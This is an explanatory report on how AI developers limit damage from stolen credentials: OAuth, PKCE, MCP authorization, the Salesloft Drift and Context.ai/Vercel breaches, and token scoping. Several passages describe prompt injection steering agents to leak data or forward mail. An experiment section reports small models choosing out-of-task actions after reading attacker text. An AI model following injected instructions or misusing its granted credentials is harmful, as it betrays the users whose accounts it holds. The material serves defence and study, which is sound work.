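# How AI developers limit the damage from stolen credentials and third-party tokens

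## What credentials are and where AI pipelines use them

A credential is any secret or signed proof that a computer system accepts as grounds for granting access. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but companies that build AI systems depend on many others because they do much of their work on other firms' machines. They keep training data in rented cloud storage and code on a code host such as GitHub. Users install the finished software from a public package registry, and customers keep their documents in applications that other firms run. A program presents a credential each time it connects from one of these services to another, and anyone who obtains that credential can usually do whatever the program could.

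The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents between October and early November 2026 (Infobae, *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). In several cases the intruders were looking for customers' access keys. A developer cannot rule out such thefts, but it can limit in advance what a thief gains from any one credential.

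### Kinds of credential

A password identifies a user and normally grants everything that user is allowed to do, so it is a poor credential to give to a program. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords with outside applications. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gains access to the whole account when it needs only part of it. The owner cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password, which revokes access for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and all the data it protects.

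An API key is a fixed secret string that identifies an account to a service. A program sends it with each request, and it usually works until someone revokes it by telling the issuing service to stop accepting it. An owner can create a separate key for each program and revoke one without affecting the others. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) get their authority. They rate the permissions of a fixed API key as coarse and its revocation as manual and irregular.

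OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, lets a user or organisation allow an application to act on its account at another service without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, which it presents with each request and which normally lasts minutes or hours. It may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard, gives a sample response that contains both tokens, with the access token expiring after 3,600 seconds. A thief who copies only that access token can use it for an hour at most. Stealing the refresh token would let the thief keep obtaining new access tokens, unless the issuing server also checks which application is requesting them.

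With workload identity, a program doesn't need a stored secret. The cloud platform already has a record of which job it started and for which customer, so it can sign a statement of this, which the program exchanges for a short-lived credential. This establishes which program is running, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, the service receiving the credential still has to find out which user and task the program is acting for.

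Apart from passwords, most of the credentials in this report are bearer tokens or work like them. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. A program puts the token in a header of its request, after the word "Bearer". The server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request, and then complies. A thief's program sends the same characters as the owner's, so the server cannot tell them apart. The thief can also use the token immediately. In two thefts that Wiz traced, Infobae reports, someone tried the stolen keys within 30 minutes, using a single home internet address to test keys from several organisations at once.

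### One model, five stages

Suppose a company wants to build a model and sell it as a coding assistant. To collect training data, it runs a program that downloads source code from a code host and datasets from a dataset host such as Hugging Face, then saves everything to a storage bucket, a named container for files at a cloud provider. The program holds a token for each host and a cloud credential for the bucket, and the engineer who wrote it may well have copies on a laptop. The host tokens need only read access, but a token made in a hurry may carry all of the engineer's own rights, including access to private repositories. The cloud credential allows writing, so a thief could alter the training data as well as copy it. The hosts are also targets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that its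 services used.

Training comes next, and for a coding model it includes practice with tools. The model receives a task and writes commands, which the training software runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A scoring program grades the result, and the training software adjusts the model. The training job needs a credential to read the dataset and save checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the model. Workload identity suits such a job. The sandbox may also need credentials, perhaps for a private package registry, a paid search service or a second model that does the grading. A thief could use the job's credential to copy an unfinished model, or the sandbox's credentials to get into accounts at outside suppliers. Unlike with ordinary software, the commands that run alongside these credentials come from a model still in training, and no one has reviewed them beforehand.

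Evaluation gives more outsiders access to credentials. The company may run its tests on a rented platform, which needs one API key to call the model and others to call rival models for comparison. Platforms often keep these keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, an evaluation platform, and compromised AI provider keys that customers had stored with the company. At Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other firms, intruders accessed secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Independent evaluators also hold keys, and METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, has disclosed the theft of one. Most of these keys let a thief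 use computing time at the owner's expense, and a key to an unreleased model also gives access to that model.

When the assistant is ready, the company publishes the software around it, such as a library in a package registry and an extension for code editors. It does this through a release pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. The pipeline holds a token for the code host, a publishing token for the registry and cloud credentials for the servers. The publishing token is probably the most dangerous, because its holder can release software under the company's name. Users' machines install an altered version as an ordinary update, and it can then collect the credentials on those machines. According to Business Standard's summary of a report by the security firm CloudSEK, one compromised package exposed credentials across thousands of projects, including cloud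 keys, repository tokens, package-publishing credentials and AI provider keys. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that cloud keys were also stolen in the compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used program for forwarding requests to AI models.

Finally, customers attach the assistant to their own applications through connectors, which let an AI product read from or act in an outside application. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. When a customer approves a connector to its mail or code, the company receives an access token for that account and often a refresh token. The company then holds credentials for its customers' accounts, and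 a thief who copies the whole store can enter many of them.

Customers that use several model providers may also concentrate their API keys in one place by running a gateway that stores them all. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a flaw in one such gateway, LiteLLM, that let any user send the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the keys. The flaw has since been fixed.

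### Three ways to lose control

A thief can take a credential from the developer itself, through malicious software on a laptop, a compromised package or a key that someone pasted into a public repository. Some leaks begin without an attacker. For example, Jones and Hardt advise against putting a bearer token in a web address because servers are likely to log the address, including the token. These losses at least happen on machines the developer controls and can examine.

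Theft from a third party is harder to detect. The evaluation platform, gateway or hosting company loses the key, while the developer's own systems remain intact and the only unusual sign it sees may be the bill. A single platform may hold keys for several providers. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach of the OpenCode Console, a service for users of an AI coding tool, may have exposed keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini. Third parties can also be breached through their own suppliers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes how intruders reached Fireworks development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. METR responded to its own loss partly by tightening its rules on placing its credentials on machines it does not run. Infobae passes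 on a warning from Fireworks that deleting a key from such a platform leaves the original valid, and that the owner has to revoke it with the provider that issued it.

In the remaining case, a program or AI agent legitimately holds a credential but uses it for something the credential's owner did not want. This can happen because of a programming error or because an agent misreads its task.

Another cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a code comment. The model may follow them as though they came from its user, and use the access that user gave it to leak data or run harmful code. Fortune (2025) reported that AI coding tools from companies including Cursor, GitHub and Google had critical vulnerabilities to this kind of attack in 2025.

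Defences against theft do little to stop misuse, because the request comes from the right program and machine and carries the right key. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a model's output should count only as a request, and that separate software should decide whether to allow it. Misuse can also lead to theft, because an agent that can read its own token can be tricked into sending it to the attacker.

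### Four questions

The damage from any of these losses depends on the answers to four questions about the credential.

1. What does it permit? The scope of a token is the list of permissions attached to it. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, recommend the minimum that the application needs.
2. Where is it accepted, and from whom? A token's audience is the service for which the issuer made it, and other services should refuse it. A sender-constrained token goes further and works only together with a private key that the rightful client holds. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend both restrictions.
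3. How long does it work? CloudSEK's researchers observe, in Business Standard, that a malicious package can vanish within minutes while the credentials it copied stay usable for weeks or months.
4. Can the program that uses it read it? A program cannot leak a secret that it never receives. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports the theft of credentials from memory among the attacks on its decoy AI servers. A credential broker, a service that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests, keeps them out of the program's memory altogether.

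The imaginary company's training job uses one token to read a single dataset. An administrator created another token to manage the company's whole organisation on the code host, and later left it in a script.

| | Dataset token | Administrator token |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Reading one dataset | Changing any repository, adding members, issuing new tokens |
| Accepted | By the dataset host, with the training job's private key | By the code host, from any computer |
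| Works for | One hour | Until someone revokes it |
| Readable by the program | No, a broker adds it | Yes, in an environment variable |

Suppose a thief breaks into both machines. The training machine has no token to copy. While the break-in lasts, the thief can send requests through the broker and copy the dataset, but cannot alter it or open another. Stealing the broker's token would also be of little use, because it expires within the hour and doesn't work without the private key. The company has still lost the secrecy of one dataset, which a short token lifetime cannot restore.

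A thief who steals an administrator token can use it to get other credentials. The thief can add a second administrator and issue new tokens, so revoking the original afterward changes little. The thief can also find a database password that somebody forgot to remove from a private repository, and edit the release pipeline so that the next build sends out the package registry's publishing token. These credentials give the thief access to the database and the registry, neither of which would have accepted the stolen token.

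Restrictions on a key can make it look safer than it is. Wiz traced two stolen keys, one of which was restricted. Infobae reports that the restricted key was used for more than a million successful calls in 13 hours, a week after the theft. Its restrictions did not stop the thieves from running models at someone else's expense.

Read-only access can also lead to much wider access if the files contain other credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays one such case from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records of coding agents' work, and credentials left in those records led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. This link was disclosed recently, and David's summary is second-hand. About a week earlier, Infobae had noted that neither company's official statements confirmed the link.

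## How an outside tool is granted access through OAuth

An AI assistant can answer more questions when it can read its user's files, mail and calendar, which are usually held by other companies. OAuth lets the user give the assistant access to those accounts. The user clicks a button, logs in and approves a list of permissions, which may take less than a minute. The assistant's maker can then keep the resulting tokens in a database for months. In 2025 and 2026, thieves stole such tokens from two AI vendors, Salesloft and Context.ai, and used them to get into accounts at other companies.

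### The authorization code flow

Suppose an architecture firm stores its contracts and drawings in an online document service, and an employee named Ana wants an AI assistant to answer questions about them. OAuth defines four roles. Ana is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The documents belong to her firm, but the document service may accept her approval for everything her account can open. The assistant is the client, the application that requests access, and it runs on its maker's servers. The document service runs a resource server, which holds the files and answers requests for them, and an authorization server, which logs users in, asks for their consent and issues tokens.

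Before any of this can happen, the assistant's maker registers with the document service. It gives the assistant's name and the web address to which users should return after logging in. In exchange it receives a client ID, which is public, and a client secret. The authorization server keeps the registration, and the maker keeps the ID and the secret. Ana can now connect her account:

1. Ana clicks "Connect documents". The assistant's server generates a long random string, the code verifier, and saves it with a record of her attempt. It also computes a hash of the string, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Then it sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with the client ID, the permissions it wants, the return address and the hash, which is called the code challenge.
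2. Ana logs in on the document service's own page, perhaps with a password and a number from her phone. The assistant's maker sees neither. The page names the assistant and asks whether it may read her documents. When she agrees, the authorization server stores the grant, which consists of her account, the client and the permissions.
3. The authorization server creates an authorization code and stores it beside the code challenge. It sends Ana's browser back to the assistant with the code in the web address. The code works once and expires within minutes, though a copy may remain in her browser's history or the assistant's logs.
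4. The assistant's server contacts the authorization server directly, without going through the browser. It sends the code, the client secret and the code verifier. The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge it stored, and marks the code as used.
5. If everything matches, the authorization server replies with an access token and often a refresh token. The assistant's maker stores both with Ana's account. The authorization server keeps a record of the refresh token so that it can recognise and revoke it. Ana's browser holds neither token.
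6. When Ana asks about a contract, the assistant sends the access token with its request for the file. The resource server checks the token and returns the text, so the assistant's maker now has a copy of that too.
7. After the access token expires, the assistant's server exchanges the refresh token for a new one. Ana doesn't see this happen. It can continue until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

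In step 3, the authorization server sends a short-lived code instead of the tokens because anything in a web address passes through the browser and can be exposed by extensions, history or server logs. The authorization server then sends the tokens over a direct connection to the tool's server.

The code verifier and code challenge belong to an addition to OAuth called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). With the usual hash function, SHA-256, they are related as follows:

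challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

BASE64URL only rewrites the hash in characters that are safe in a web address. Malicious software on Ana's phone might intercept the code on its way back to the assistant, and it may have seen the challenge as well. But the authorization server requires the verifier, which has never passed through the phone. A verifier made from 32 random bytes has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. PKCE matters most for assistants that run as apps on a phone or laptop. Such an app can't keep a client secret, because every user's copy would contain the same one, but it can generate a new verifier for each login.

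PKCE protects only the authorization code. The access token from step 5 is normally a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it without the verifier. A refresh token is harder to use if the authorization server also requires the client secret, but someone who has broken into the maker's servers may well find that secret there too, because the assistant needs it for step 7.

### Why multi-factor login does not protect an issued token

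Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password, such as the number from Ana's phone. The authorization server checks this proof in step 2, before it issues anything. In step 6, the resource server checks only the token. It can't require a number from Ana's phone, because the request comes from the assistant's server and Ana may not be there to supply one. OAuth exists partly so that software can work while its user is away, but this also lets a thief use a copied token without the second proof.

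Multi-factor login can still stop a thief who knows Ana's password from logging in as her and approving a malicious application, but someone who already holds a valid token does not need to log in. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack uses the term "authorization sprawl" for the access that legitimate tokens give attackers across connected systems. He observes that such attacks often go undetected because the attacker uses only access that the user already had (Krebs on Security, 2025).

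The risk grows with the number of customers whose tokens a vendor stores. A website can store only hashes of its users' passwords because it only needs to check whether a password matches. The assistant's maker can't do this with Ana's tokens because it has to send the actual token to the document service. It can encrypt its database, but its software must be able to decrypt the tokens to use them, so a thief with enough control over that software can decrypt them too. The firms that connected their documents would not see a failed login, and their own security staff could not have prevented the break-in.

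### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

The assistant's maker registered by hand with one document service, but it would struggle to do the same with every service its customers might want to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deals with this by letting an AI application discover where to log in. In the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, the AI application contains the OAuth client. The resource server is an MCP server, a program that offers a service's data and functions to AI applications. The authorization server may run alongside the MCP server or belong to a different organisation.

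The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the standard web error 401 ("Unauthorized") and gives the address of a document that names its authorization server. The client then fetches the authorization server's description, which lists its login and token addresses. The client identifies itself, then opens the user's browser, and the flow continues much as it did for Ana, including PKCE. The client must also state which MCP server the token is for, and that MCP server must refuse tokens issued for any other.

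A client can identify itself in several ways. Its maker may have registered it in advance, as in Ana's case. Otherwise the client can use a web address as its ID, and the authorization server reads the application's details that the maker has published there. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets the client ask the authorization server to create an ID for it on the spot. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists that method as deprecated, so new software should avoid it, although it remains available for older authorization servers.

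The July revision also addresses a risk of connecting one assistant to many services. An assistant with twenty connections may use twenty authorization servers, and an attacker could be running one of them. The attacker would try to confuse the client about which server issued a code, so that the client sends a legitimate server's code to the attacker. To prevent this, the client records the expected server's identifier before it opens the browser. The authorization server should include its own identifier in the reply, and if the two differ, the client must not send the code anywhere.

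This check has a gap for now because authorization servers are encouraged, but not required, to include the identifier. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. According to the Model Context Protocol text, a future revision will probably make the identifier compulsory. Another change listed in the protocol forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another.

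In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) counts six authorization refinements in the revision, all based on established OAuth practice. He expects refresh tokens to become more important with AI agents, because an agent may keep working across several systems long after its user has left. If he is right, AI vendors will store more long-lived tokens that a thief could steal.

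Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections don't use OAuth. Authorization is optional in MCP, and its OAuth flow applies only to servers that the client reaches over the web. An MCP server can also run on the user's computer and exchange messages with the AI application through standard input and output. Under the MCP specification, these servers should not follow the OAuth flow and should take their credentials from the environment instead, which can mean a fixed API key in an environment variable or a settings file. A buyer therefore can't tell from "supports MCP" on a product page which kind of credential the product will hold.

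Counts of MCP's popularity also don't show how many servers use OAuth and how many use fixed keys. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Those downloads don't measure the number of servers, because one developer's automated builds can produce thousands of downloads. The count of public agent tools that Surapani and colleagues cite does not separate tools that use OAuth from those that use fixed keys. A company has to inspect its own connectors one by one to find the split among them.

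### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software for sales teams. Its Drift product is an AI chatbot that talks to visitors on a company's website and passes their details to the company's other applications, most often Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records and support cases. To connect to those applications, Drift held OAuth tokens for each customer's accounts.

Updates on Salesloft's *Trust Center* describe the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. The intruders began with Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and searched for secrets using personal access tokens, which are credentials that developers create for themselves. They later got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's threat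 intelligence staff (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes the thefts that followed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders use Salesloft's GitHub account and explore its systems |
| 8 to 18 August | They export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read e-mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
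| 26 August | Google publishes its advisory |
| 28 August | Google extends the warning to every service connected to Drift |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The Salesforce start and end dates are approximate because the advisory qualifies them with "as early as" and "at least". Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft has not published the date the intruders copied the tokens.

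The thieves wanted more credentials. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves first counted the records in a victim's Salesforce account, then exported large numbers of them, including user records and support cases. Customers reporting a technical problem sometimes paste a key or an error log into a support case, and the text stays there after the problem is solved. The thieves searched the exported data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

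Such searches can be quick because many secrets have a recognisable form. The identifiers of long-lived AWS keys, for example, begin with AKIA. The advisory recommends that victims search their own records for AKIA, Snowflake's web address, and words such as "password" and "secret". One of the sample queries that Salesloft published searches for known patterns inside Salesforce itself, so the thieves may have done some of the searching before exporting anything.

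Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, describes in detail how the attacker used this method. On 9 August the attacker tested a Cloudflare API token using TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets in text and can check whether they work. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from. On 12 August the attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen Drift credential. Over the next few days the attacker counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up the limits on large requests.

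The export on 17 August took just over three minutes and included the text of the support cases. The attacker then deleted the export job from Salesforce, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had included in their messages. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had used them. Salesloft had revoked the Drift connection on 20 August, three days before anyone told Cloudflare what had happened.

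That revocation covered only Salesforce. Each service checks the tokens issued for it, so a token for a Google mailbox keeps working after Salesforce cancels its own. Salesloft at first believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but Google then found that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a feature that connects to mailboxes, and had already used some on 9 August. The software company Elastic found that the thieves had access to one of its mailboxes through Drift Email, even though its Salesforce account was untouched.

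Larsen and colleagues therefore advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security went further, writing that the thieves had stolen valid tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google's advisory confirms misuse only of tokens for Salesforce and Drift Email. Either way, customers who waited for proof would have left working tokens with the thieves.

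OAuth didn't prevent the theft, but it let Salesloft cut off many connections at once. The company replaced the client secrets that it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't do this for applications connected with API keys, so customers had to revoke each old key with its provider and create a new one.

### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for developers. On 19 April 2026 it disclosed that someone had broken into its internal systems after compromising Context.ai, a maker of AI tools. Both companies published notices that agree on the main events.

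Context.ai released its AI Office Suite for consumers in June 2025. Users could let its agents act in their other applications through a connection that another company supplied. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that the company found and stopped an intrusion into its AWS environment in March 2026, informed one customer and closed the environment. The company concluded only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the intruder had "likely" also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. Closing the environment would not have disabled any copied tokens, because the services that accept them run elsewhere.

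Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai also says that Vercel's settings for Google Workspace (Google's package of mail, documents and user accounts for organisations) appear to have allowed this. Vercel's bulletin (2026) confirms that an employee used the tool but doesn't mention the permissions or the settings.

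According to the bulletin, the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved on to internal systems that held customers' environment variables. Neither notice explains how an OAuth token led to control of the whole Workspace account, or how the attacker got from there into the Vercel account. The attacker may have used a login or password-reset link in the employee's email for that second step, but neither company has confirmed this.

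A customer can mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back later. Vercel can turn the others, which it calls "non-sensitive", back into readable text, for instance so that a developer can check a value. The attacker listed and decrypted non-sensitive variables.

The label describes the setting that the customer chose, which may have little to do with the contents. Vercel advised customers to replace any API keys, database passwords and signing keys that they had not marked as sensitive, and to do so before deleting a project. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company stores all customers' variables encrypted. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it did not prevent this theft because the attacker was inside a system that could decrypt the values.

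Vercel describes the affected customers as a limited subset, plus a small number of accounts it found later. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* reports Vercel as saying it had no evidence that sensitive variables were accessed. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October.

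The security firm Trend Micro traces the intrusion to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other login data. Neither company's notice mentions the infection. An earlier version of Trend Micro's analysis put the beginning around June 2024, about 20 months earlier, and such a large correction suggests that the firm was working from indirect evidence. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a seller using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and asked $2 million for the data.

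Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* describes the case as a double supply chain attack because the attacker used Context.ai to reach Vercel and then used Vercel to reach its customers, who may never have heard of Context.ai. Vercel believes the Context.ai compromise may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations.

### Employee consent and administrator approval

A company can let employees approve outside applications themselves or require an administrator to approve each one first. If employees can approve applications themselves, Ana has her assistant working within a minute, but she has to judge the vendor from a name and a list of permissions, and her firm may not know the connection exists. If Context.ai's account is right, the breach at Vercel began with one person's approval of a consumer product.

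When an administrator must approve access, Ana's click sends a request instead of issuing a token. The administrator can then check who the vendor is, how it stores tokens, and whether the assistant needs every permission on its list. The administrator could easily refuse a consumer product that requested "Allow All".

Requiring an administrator to approve each application causes delays. If 40 requests arrive in a week and each takes half an hour to review, the administrator spends 20 hours on them, and the people at the end of the queue wait for days. Some may bypass the review instead. Ana could upload the contracts to the assistant by hand, or create an API key and paste it in, and her firm could no longer see the connection it wanted to control. A company can shorten the queue by letting employees approve applications that request only their name and e-mail address, and reviewing those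 that request access to files or mail.

An administrator can now decide once, for all employees, which MCP servers they can access. Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* describes the method, called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, in which a company's employee login system grants access to the MCP servers on an approved list. Raj dates its release to 18 June 2026, and the login company Descope notes that the July revision of MCP is the first official one to include it. Employees would wait only for servers that aren't yet on the list. The method also makes the login system more valuable to an attacker, who could use it to reach every server on the list.

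Requiring an administrator's approval would probably not have prevented the Drift thefts. When Salesloft told customers how to reconnect Salesforce, it addressed the instructions to their Drift administrators, which suggests those companies had set up the connections deliberately. Drift was a well-known product with an ordinary business purpose, so a reviewer in 2024 would have had little reason to refuse it.

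An administrator's approval can also make a theft worse if it opens every employee's account to the application at once. When Ana approves an assistant herself, the token normally gives access only to what she can access. This kind of limit helped in the Drift case. Larsen and colleagues state that the thieves could not have opened any Workspace accounts except those specifically connected to Drift.

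Administrator approval helps a firm find the connection after a theft. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application and urged Workspace administrators to check whether anyone in their organisations had used it. A firm with a list of approved applications can check quickly and revoke the access for everyone. When Cloudflare reviewed its connections after its loss, it disconnected every outside application from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets and stricter controls.

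## Limiting what a token permits

A thief can use a stolen token only for requests that the service accepts with it. The first limit on those requests is the token's scope, its list of permissions.

### How a service checks a scope

When a service receives a request, it looks up the token's scopes in its own records or reads them from the token's signed text. It then compares them with the scopes the requested action needs. GitHub includes both lists in the headers of its reply. In an example from GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, a program requests a user's profile. The headers show that the token has the scopes `repo` and `user` and that the action checks for `user`, so the request passes.

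The service also checks the account behind the token. On GitHub, a scope can restrict what a token does but never gives it a right that the user lacks. The token's real power is therefore the overlap between the two:

effective permission = token's scope ∩ account's rights

A token can do only what its scope and its user's own permissions both allow. Suppose a developer named Omar can change 60 of his company's private repositories and only read another 200. The scope `repo` allows a program to read and write code, but if Omar's token has that scope, it can change only the 60 and read the 200, because Omar can't change the 200 himself.

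The access a token gives can grow while its scope stays the same. If Omar joins a new project in June, a token with the `repo` scope that he approved in January also covers that project's repository. To know what the token permits today, an administrator has to check both its scope and Omar's current rights.

### One pull request, three tokens

Omar asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository called `billing`. The agent has to push a branch, which is a separate version of the code containing its changes, and open a pull request, which proposes those changes for review. To do this, it needs write access to the contents and pull requests of one repository. Omar's company could give it any of three tokens.

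Omar could approve the agent as an OAuth app. GitHub has no OAuth scope for a single repository, and the scope `public_repo` covers only public ones, so the agent has to request `repo`. Even an app that only reads private code needs this scope, according to GitHub's advice to developers. The `repo` scope also covers a repository's collaborators and webhooks, and some of the organisation's settings, including team memberships. Webhooks send automatic notices to outside addresses.

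Omar could instead create a fine-grained personal access token. GitHub (2022) introduced these tokens, which let developers choose no access, read access, or read and write access for each kind of data, and restrict a token to one repository. An organisation's owners can require their approval before such a token can access the organisation's data, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. Fine-grained tokens don't yet support every feature of the older kind, so some programs can't switch to them.

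The company could also register the agent as a GitHub App, which has an identity of its own, and install it for a chosen set of repositories. To get a token, the app's server signs a short statement with the app's private key and sends it to GitHub with a request such as this:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["billing"],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
}
```

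GitHub replies with an installation token that works for one hour. If the server's request doesn't specify repositories or permissions, the token covers every repository the company opened to the app and carries every permission the app was granted. A carelessly written request can therefore produce a broad token even in a well-designed system.

| With a stolen copy, a thief could | OAuth token with `repo` | Fine-grained token for `billing` | Installation token for `billing` |
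|---|---|---|---|
| Read private code | Wherever Omar can | In `billing` | In `billing` |
| Push changes | Wherever Omar can | In `billing` | In `billing` |
| Add an outside collaborator | Wherever Omar can | No | No |
| Change team memberships | Wherever Omar can | No | No |
| Act under the name of | Omar | Omar | The app |

A thief who adds a collaborator keeps access after the token stops working. The `repo` scope doesn't let a thief delete a repository, which requires the `delete_repo` scope. Changing the files that control GitHub's automated jobs also requires a separate scope, `workflow`, though a thief without it can still commit such a file if an identical one exists on another branch.

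Both narrow tokens let a thief change the code in `billing`. If the company doesn't require a second person to review changes to the main branch, the thief may be able to push there directly. With the fine-grained token, the thief's comments and approvals also appear under Omar's name, so his colleagues may trust them.

The installation token looks best for this job because a stolen copy stops working after an hour. But anyone who steals the app's private key can request new tokens for every repository and permission the app has, so the company should keep that key on another machine and give the agent only the token.

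### Why fixed scopes suit agents badly

Omar's company could name a repository because it knew the task. Ana, the architect's employee who connected an assistant to her firm's documents, might also connect it to her mail in March, then ask it in June to send a contract to a client. Unless she wants to approve access again in June, the assistant has to hold permission to send mail from March onward, including the many days when she wants only a summary.

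A "send e-mail" permission also doesn't restrict who receives the messages. If a prompt injection makes the assistant forward Ana's inbox to a stranger, the mail service receives a valid token with the right scope and delivers the message. Surapani and colleagues describe this as the confused deputy problem, in which a go-between uses its authority for a purpose the original requester had no right to. They propose a separate check on the model's requests, which has to run before every tool call.

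A service could offer finer scopes, such as permission to transfer up to $500. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach quickly becomes unworkable. Each added detail multiplies the number of scopes, so covering 50 recipients and 10 amount ranges would take 500. Some details also aren't known when the user gives consent. If a user wants to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the agent has to look up the balance before it can work out the amount.

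Incremental consent lets an application start with few permissions and request another when a task first needs it. GitHub lets an app send its user through the approval page again, though the user can refuse or grant less than the app requested. Ana's assistant could start with permission to read and ask in June for permission to send, when she has a particular message in mind. But once she agrees, it can send mail to anyone, and it keeps that permission after the contract has gone out.

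An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application describe the intended action in more detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published it in 2023 as RFC 9396. The application adds a parameter named `authorization_details` to its usual request. For Ana's contract, it might contain:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "outgoing_email",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipients": ["client@example.com"],
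    "attachments": ["contract-17.pdf"]
  }
]
```

The standard requires a `type` and defines a few common fields, such as `actions`. A service adds any other fields its types need, and `recipients` and `attachments` are invented for this example. The authorization server can show Ana the details before she agrees. The mail service can then refuse any message addressed to anyone except the client.

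This only works with services that have defined such types and written code to enforce them. Sharma and colleagues also object that an agent with a long task would need a separate approval for each call, because every value must be definite when the user approves it. For the quarter of a balance, the agent would have to look up the balance, calculate the amount and then ask the user to approve it.

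### Experiments with permissions for one task

Even if an agent follows an attacker's instruction, the service can refuse the request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each scenario, a model received a task, fetched content containing an attacker's instruction, and chose its next action.

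The test software recorded that action once and sent the identical request under four sets of rules, so any difference in outcome could not come from the model choosing a different action. It reset the data each time. One set of rules accepted a broad bearer token. The other three allowed only the actions and resources that the task needed. The first of these checked only the token's scope, the second also required a sender-constrained token, and the third left the decision to a separate policy program.

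Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the attacker's text, and 2,054 of those decisions were to do something outside the model's task. The service carried out 1,649 of those requests with the broad token and none with any of the narrow ones. With the broad token, the share of decisions that led the service to carry out such a request ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The sender-constrained token blocked no more requests than the token limited only by scope, as expected, since the misled agent was the token's rightful holder.

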